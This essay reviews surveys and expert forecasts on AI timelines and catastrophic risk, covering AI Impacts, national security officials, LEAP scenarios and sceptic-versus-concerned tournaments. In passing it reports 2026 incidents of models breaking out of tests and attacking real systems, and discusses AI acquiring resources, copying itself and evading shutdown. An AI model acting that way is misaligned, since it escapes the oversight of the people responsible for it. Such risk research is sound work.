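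The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a piece of software. They expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

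Overall, 35% agreed that we can always turn our AIs off. Average agreement differed greatly between professions.

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
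| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Every average in the first column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions. Most of them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also took part in.

Field reports that people in the "tool" cluster prefer shorter timelines. The survey asked when we should build AGI, not when respondents expected it, and the answers ranged from "never" to as fast as possible. The finding therefore doesn't prove that short timelines go with low concern, since someone could expect AGI in 2028 and wish that nobody would ever build it. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, and those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. This gap is unsurprising, since people are usually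 keener to have something soon if they think they can control it.

The last two rows of the table are the survey's closest measures of expected timing. The academics and industry professionals were more inclined than the safety researchers to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they were also more doubtful that existing methods can produce AGI. So they may be less worried partly because they think AGI is distant. If so, they hold only one of the two beliefs, and news of faster progress could make them more worried. Forty-two percent accepted the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, but this doesn't show whether timing explains their views, because the statement combines a date with a judgement about what deserves attention. A person who expects AGI in fifteen years could reasonably agree or disagree with it.

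Among respondents, 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Their position resembles the view that the risk is manageable if people work to reduce it.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different aims would all tend to seek things like survival and resources, because these help with almost any aim. Among respondents who knew the idea of "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

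But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so their worry could explain their knowledge rather than the reverse. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variance in the other. Field also gave respondents a few pages to read, in some cases a direct argument for the danger, and this barely changed their answers. That may be too little reading to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main cause.

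### National security professionals

The officials who would have to respond to a dangerous AI expect AGI early but give fairly low estimates of the risk of catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and recommendations from them, and offered each participant $150.

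The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. The think tank wrote the questions, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, and says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions. It acknowledges in its report that recruiting through its own networks may have favoured people especially interested in AI risk.

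The survey described AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median forecast for its arrival was 2032, a year earlier than the summit guests' forecast for a somewhat different milestone, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median forecast for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said it would never happen.

These professionals gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75% and clusters towards both ends. Their estimates of disaster were much lower. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Most chose a lower figure, commonly between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%.

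These answers imply that most losses of control wouldn't end in mass death. If someone gives a 33% chance of AI outside human control and a 3% chance of the catastrophe, at most one loss of control in eleven would lead to the catastrophe, even if every such catastrophe began with a loss of control. These professionals seem to rely more on the fourth premise from the previous section, that failure is seldom catastrophic, than on confidence in the safeguards. When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

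The wording may explain part of the gap. "Outside human control" could mean that an AI has escaped for good, or that an agent broke into a computer system and engineers shut it down a day later. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed incidents of the second kind, in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked real systems. As Tkeshelashvili points out in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey closed on 15 July, just before the first of these incidents became public. The same respondents might give different figures now.

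The survey also includes an unusual question about how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. This question addresses the third meaning of "manageable". The largest group of respondents, 35%, would accept a risk of less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Fifty-six people estimated the risk and also gave the highest level they would accept. About 25 of them (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) put the two in the same range, and 22 (39%) put the risk in a lower range. The first two groups together make up the published headline figure of 61% who judged the risk to be at or above what they find acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues overstate this result when they write elsewhere that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their own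 threshold. Only 45% of those who answered both questions clearly held that view, and only half the sample answered both. The ranges are too coarse to show whether the nine people in the middle group held it too. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili also overstated respondents' confidence by describing them as very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, when their median estimate was 33%.

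The 22 respondents who put the risk below their limit think it is manageable in that third sense. If their AGI forecasts resemble the other respondents', about 18 of them also expect AGI by 2035 and so hold both beliefs. The report doesn't cross-tabulate the answers, so the real number could be higher or lower.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have asked about AI timelines and risk in the same questionnaire for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2025) conducted their survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, long before they posted it online that year. The experts they surveyed gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and roughly a one in three chance that the development would turn out badly for humanity.

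The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. The 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. About half of them, 1,321 people, answered the question on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment that the Harvard event later adapted. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures.

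Many of these researchers were both optimistic and worried, and the two views are compatible. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

AI Impacts has published the survey's anonymised answers, which could show whether researchers who give earlier dates see more danger. Apparently nobody has published that comparison, and no newer wave seems to report one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reworks the timing answers in detail and provides reusable code, but it deals with how to combine forecasts of dates. Any comparison would have to account for the fact that AI Impacts gave different people different versions of the questions. Even so, if 600 people had answered the same two questions, the margin of error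 on the correlation would be about 0.08 either way, compared with about 0.25 for the summit's guests.

A correlation between timing and risk might still look quite different depending on which timing question researchers were asked. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but even odds that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly wording affects expert forecasts, and adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI that could be used to check them.

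Critics also dispute whether these surveys measure ordinary scientific opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The movement's critics say this focus distracts from harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that worried researchers were heavily overrepresented.

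Between the AI researchers and the summit's guests, the group with the later date gives the lower risk, but the national security professionals don't fit this pattern. They expect AGI about as early as the guests do, yet most of them put the chance of extinction below 1%. Some of the difference comes from the questions, because the security survey asked about extinction within fifty years and left out disempowerment, which made up most of the risk for some of the guests. But experience of wars and past technologies may also incline officials to expect disasters that are terrible but limited. If so, a change in their timelines wouldn't change the kind of failure they expect.

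### AI company staff and the public

Anthropic's employees have some of the shortest timelines on record. In August 2026 the company polled 1,334 of them while the research firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public and 44% of another public sample in September. The staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%.

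The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve and hardly differed about what it can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the same results, notes that about a quarter of each group thought current systems could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public said AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of the staff. The article also notes a conflict of interest, since high expectations of AI raise the value of a company that sells it.

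The reported results link AI capability to harm only for jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and NDTV reports that the relationship was very similar in each. Neither report mentions a question about catastrophe. The surveys therefore show that Anthropic's staff expect very capable AI soon, but not how many of them agree with their chief executive that the risks can be made very small.

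Public polls about the dangers of AI often don't ask when people expect AGI. A survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found in October 2026 that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the speed is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The answer "too fast" is about the present pace, so it could come from someone who expects AGI next year or from a truck driver who never expects AGI but fears losing their job.

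In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States needs it to compete, but they wanted development to slow down, with companies and the government sharing responsibility for it. This is close to the second meaning of "manageable", that the danger is real and the right action can contain it. However, respondents doubted that AI companies would manage it responsibly by themselves.

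The share of people who fear AI acting on its own depends on the poll's wording and timing. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports on an earlier Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans from late 2025. The fear of a rogue AI destroying civilisation ranked last in that survey, at 27%, compared with 64% for job losses. Destroying civilisation is a much stronger claim than harming people, and the run of incidents in the summer of 2026 happened between the two polls.

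A few polls ask the public about both timing and danger. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, who read short descriptions of the terms before answering. About half (49%) expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards.

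At least 15% must therefore have both expected expert-level AI within two years and thought serious harm likely without safeguards. The share who expected it that soon but did not think harm likely could be anywhere from zero to about a third, because the institute's summary doesn't show how the answers to the two questions overlap. Even that range is hard to use, because the question about harm was limited to advanced AI without proper safeguards. Amodei would presumably agree that such AI is likely to cause serious harm, and so would anyone who thinks the risk is manageable because safeguards work. The answer to this question is more useful to a campaign for tighter rules than an answer about AI with safeguards would be.

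The public may also mean something different by these terms. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American adult expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The survey did not define the terms. Most researchers would place AGI and human-level AI at about the same time. Many respondents probably took "general" to describe chatbots that can talk about anything, so a very short public timeline for AGI may be weak evidence of when people expect the world to change.

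The most detailed evidence on public opinion comes from Sweden. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked 1,026 Swedes whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. Only 28% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, while 34% thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some Swedes apparently find it easier to imagine a machine beyond human control than one that can do every job, perhaps because "all types of jobs" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing.

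Among people who expected both human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence, those who gave an early date for one usually gave an early date for the other (a correlation of 0.70). This is much stronger than the −0.25 from the summit, but it measures something different, because it relates two dates and leaves out everyone who thinks AI will reach human level and remain under control. Part of it also reflects a general tendency to expect things early or late, since even the dates for medical breakthroughs and uncontrollable superintelligence correlated at 0.42.

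Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their answers. In the largest group, which made up 47% of the sample, most people expected medical breakthroughs and better living standards, and only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In a second group, which made up 42% of the sample, 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The first group seems to hold the general public's version of the belief that AI risk is manageable. But the researchers left out answers about human-level AI when forming the groups, because human-level AI is neither good nor bad in itself, so many of these optimists may expect AI to remain a useful medical tool.

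About 13% of the Swedish respondents expected AI to do every job within ten years, and 66% thought it would never lead to superintelligence beyond human control. Anyone in both groups has a short timeline and little fear of losing control. The published tables don't show how many respondents were in both, so the share could be anywhere from none to about 13%.

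## Forecasts of harm if progress is fast

Asking the same person to estimate the risk first under slow AI progress and then under rapid progress avoids comparing people with different general outlooks. General pessimism raises both estimates, so the difference between them shows how much that person thinks speed affects the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) this kind of question. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments).

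### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The panel made the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant. The panel's first survey described this as AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday, but rarely finds a new solution to a hard research problem. If progress is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. There is also a moderate scenario, but the institute's summary gives no risk figures for it.

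The panel estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe, meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, also gives the panel's forecasts without assuming any scenario. All figures in the table are medians.

| Catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no scenario | Experts, rapid progress | Superforecasters, no scenario |
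|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

The experts' figure for 2030 is 12.5 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for the two later dates it is 5 times as high. In absolute terms, the increase is less than one percentage point for 2030 but eight percentage points for 2100.

The forecast that assumes no particular scenario is a better starting point than the slow-progress forecast when reacting to news of faster progress, because it already gives rapid progress some weight. An expert with the median views who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 5% to 10%. Insider.gr reports that assuming rapid progress also roughly doubled the superforecasters' estimates, which would put them at about 5%.

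The experts gave estimates for both slow and rapid progress, but the published medians don't show how much each expert's estimate changed between the two. The median expert may not be the same person in both scenarios. Some experts may have raised their estimate twentyfold and others not at all, and the summary doesn't show how many did either. The differences are probably wide, since in the panel's first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

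Under rapid progress, nine of the ten percentage points of risk in the median expert's forecast come after 2030. The risk grows by about 0.2 points a year until 2050 and 0.1 points a year after that. So the typical expert, imagining AI that beats the best humans at nearly everything, expects people to live alongside it for decades at a low yearly risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is more than twice the chance the median expert gives to a lesser catastrophe by 2050, even under rapid progress.

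In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. That expectation is a form of the premise that failure is seldom catastrophic because people notice and correct it. Insider.gr lists several paths to mass death, including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and AI turning against humanity. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of existential risk. It would include a pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover, but not a takeover that left nearly everyone alive.

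The panel also forecast catastrophes of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median forecast was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, and its 2% risk implies a total of about 7%. Subtracting the AI risk leaves roughly 5% for all other causes in both scenarios. On these rough figures, the experts expect fast AI progress to add risk without much reducing the risk from other causes.

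Most of these experts don't expect rapid progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the panel's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

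The scenario forecasts therefore mostly show what people with long timelines think would happen if progress were faster than they expect. People may think less carefully about a world they don't expect to see. The risk estimates of the panellists who expect AGI within ten years would be a much more direct test of whether the two beliefs tend to occur together, but the institute's summary doesn't report them separately.

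### Smaller harms

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. The experts' forecasts therefore imply an overall chance of about 16% by 2031. The experts most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

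Superforecasters consider a major accident more likely than the experts do, but their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is less than half the experts'. Every catastrophe would also count as a major event, so the experts' medians imply that about one in 31 futures with a major event would include a catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. The superforecasters have little confidence that AI will be safe in ordinary use, but they are relaxed about catastrophe because they expect failures to stop far short of it.

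Faster AI progress raises forecasts of everyday harm less than forecasts of catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, or 52% more. The gap was 24% for 2026 and 43% for 2028. With rapid progress, experts saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming a particular speed of progress, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same.

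Another group of experts gave much higher probabilities for medium-sized harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants rated each risk anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and revised their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

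If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts' 16% for a single event by 2031. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the Delphi list includes slow harms, such as unemployment and environmental damage, that no single event would cause. The choice of experts may also explain some of the difference.

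The experts in the Delphi study also estimated the risks assuming cost-effective mitigation. Their estimates for all 24 fell, but five stayed above 10% and none dropped below 5%. IDM notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The experts apparently believe that feasible action would help but still leave several risks too high by that standard.

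### Doubts about the scenarios

When the institute published the panel's first results in November 2025, a critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030. Respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were asked which scenario would best match reality, so a world with even less progress would still count as slow. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

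Events have since weakened the objection, at least in mathematics. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways. If that part of the scenario is already out of date, the experts' figures for slow progress rest partly on conditions that no longer hold, and comparing moderate with rapid progress would be more useful.

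*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, first mistakenly said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure that progress will be mixed, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid, could answer 30%. So could an expert who sees a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, though only this second expert thinks a transformed world is a serious possibility. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question as asking for his own probability.

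The institute corrected the wording. It defended the question, saying that it can score the answers in 2030 and that the panel's joint judgement is more reliable than any one member's. The AGI forecasts are another reason not to read the 23% as a probability. AGI as the institute defines it is an easier milestone than the rapid scenario, yet the median expert gives it only about a 20% chance by 2039. The mistake doesn't affect the risk forecasts, because those take a scenario as given, but multiplying them by 23% would not give a valid overall risk.

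The risk forecasts have a different limit, which is that they don't show how much of the risk is caused by fast progress itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains the problem with an election. Forecasters might correctly predict a weak economy if the opposition wins, because a weak economy would make the opposition win. That doesn't mean its victory would harm the economy. Similarly, an expert might imagine that rapid progress comes from a race in which companies neglect safety, and forecast a high risk partly because of the race. So the fivefold gap between the scenarios doesn't mean that a government could cut the risk to a fifth by slowing AI down.

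Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike shown beside the question, it was about 1 in 15 million. The panel's 0.08% and 0.1% could be similarly sensitive to the format, which is a reason to give the comparison between scenarios more weight than either figure alone.

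### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The panel's medians don't show how widely people disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who thought the risk from AI was low and 11 who thought it was high, to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the sceptics as nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

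Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three appear to have believed that action could reduce the risk.

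"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The definition excluded a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control, and including it would probably have raised the estimates.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while a finding that AI can't do this would reassure the concerned group. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about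 5%.

The effect is small because even good evidence on one point leaves most of the argument unsettled. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a fairly informative question, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would raise it to 3.4% if a certain event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Even the higher estimate is far below 20%. The sceptics generally wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour before accepting theoretical arguments. In the summer of 2026, models broke out of tests and attacked real systems, which is roughly the kind of demonstration they wanted, though breaking out of a test is easier than surviving attempts at shutdown. The LEAP survey closed before companies disclosed those incidents.

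Expectations for the next few years, including AI's economic effects and many of its capabilities, explained little of the disagreement. The groups agreed that powerful AI would probably come this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed much more about how long it would take AI to get far beyond humans in every relevant domain. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI, and how well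 society would respond to the danger.

So two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 and still belong to opposite groups, because one expects AI to be running the world by 2045 and the other thinks that is centuries off. But the gap between 2045 and 2450 explains less than it seems to, because a late date partly restates the belief that the risk this century is low. AI that hasn't displaced humans by 2100 can hardly have wiped them out by then. People could also interpret the question differently, since some might count relying on trustworthy AI advisers as displacement and others might not.

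The groups nearly agreed on the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population through misalignment, or reduce human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. If the sceptics' 30% were spread perfectly evenly, about 2 percentage points would fall before 2100.

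The sceptics consider AI less dangerous this century mainly because they expect the decisive changes to come later. Several also refused to call their own estimates acceptable. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. These forecasters consider the risk lower than the other side does, but they don't consider it manageable in the sense of being low enough to accept.

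In making their forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

### What safeguards would do to biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined how much people could do about a danger that AI increases. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments.

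The question about safeguards used a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and blocked attempts to trick them into giving dangerous help, and if major economies also required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

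The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). If the yearly risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them, compared with 3% at the baseline. The experts didn't estimate how the same measures would affect the 1.5%, though nothing about that scenario suggests they would fail completely.

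Most of these experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who stood by the conditional forecast would have had to raise the estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%, unless safeguards were in place. That expert could still have thought that ordinary regulation would reverse most of the increase.

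This is the clearest example in the institute's work of short timelines combined with a risk that feasible action can make low. The same may not be true of other dangers. Someone making a virus usually has to buy materials, which companies can refuse to sell, but a misaligned AI might not depend on anything so easy to control. Even for viruses, the low figure assumes that nobody releases a capable model that anyone can download and modify.

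The forecast also assumes that governments act. The LEAP experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the probability at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the question's criteria, because the models were already out, but it suggests that governments may act faster than the panel expected.

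### How far to trust the forecasters

The institute can now check some of the forecasts from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Participants had four months to persuade one another and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

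By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute scored in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Their worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

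Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that trends would continue. They were too hopeful about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology.

Todd finds the same pattern in forecasts made in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Todd, who had joined the LEAP panel, expected faster progress than most of its members. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem such as one of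 the Millennium Prize problems.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Participants in the forecasting survey that Epoch AI scored predicted 2025 scores on FrontierMath almost exactly, although they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasters have been wrong about what AI can do more often than about how quickly it changes the world, and the speed of those changes may matter more for catastrophe.

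Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works well in most fields. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be an exception, where it works better to reason from broad ideas such as the steady gains from more computing power. But AI abilities tend to advance together, so forecasters' many misses on AI could also be one piece of bad luck, after which the usual method will work again.

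The scenario forecasts can still be useful if the LEAP experts are wrong about how fast AI will progress. If they are right about how dangerous each speed would be, a reader who is confident of rapid progress can use the 10% column and ignore the experts' timelines. This doesn't help if the experts' habit of expecting slow change has also lowered their estimate of the effects of rapid progress.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This may be partly because the participants differed so little in accuracy, and because the score mixes AI with subjects such as renewable energy. The result does not support the idea that worried forecasters are worse at forecasting than calm ones, or the reverse.

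Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, think estimates of existential risk shouldn't guide policy at all. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates aren't based on any tested model, and that a government should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to people who reject them. Their objection is limited to existential risk, and Narayanan advises LEAP and values its other forecasts highly.

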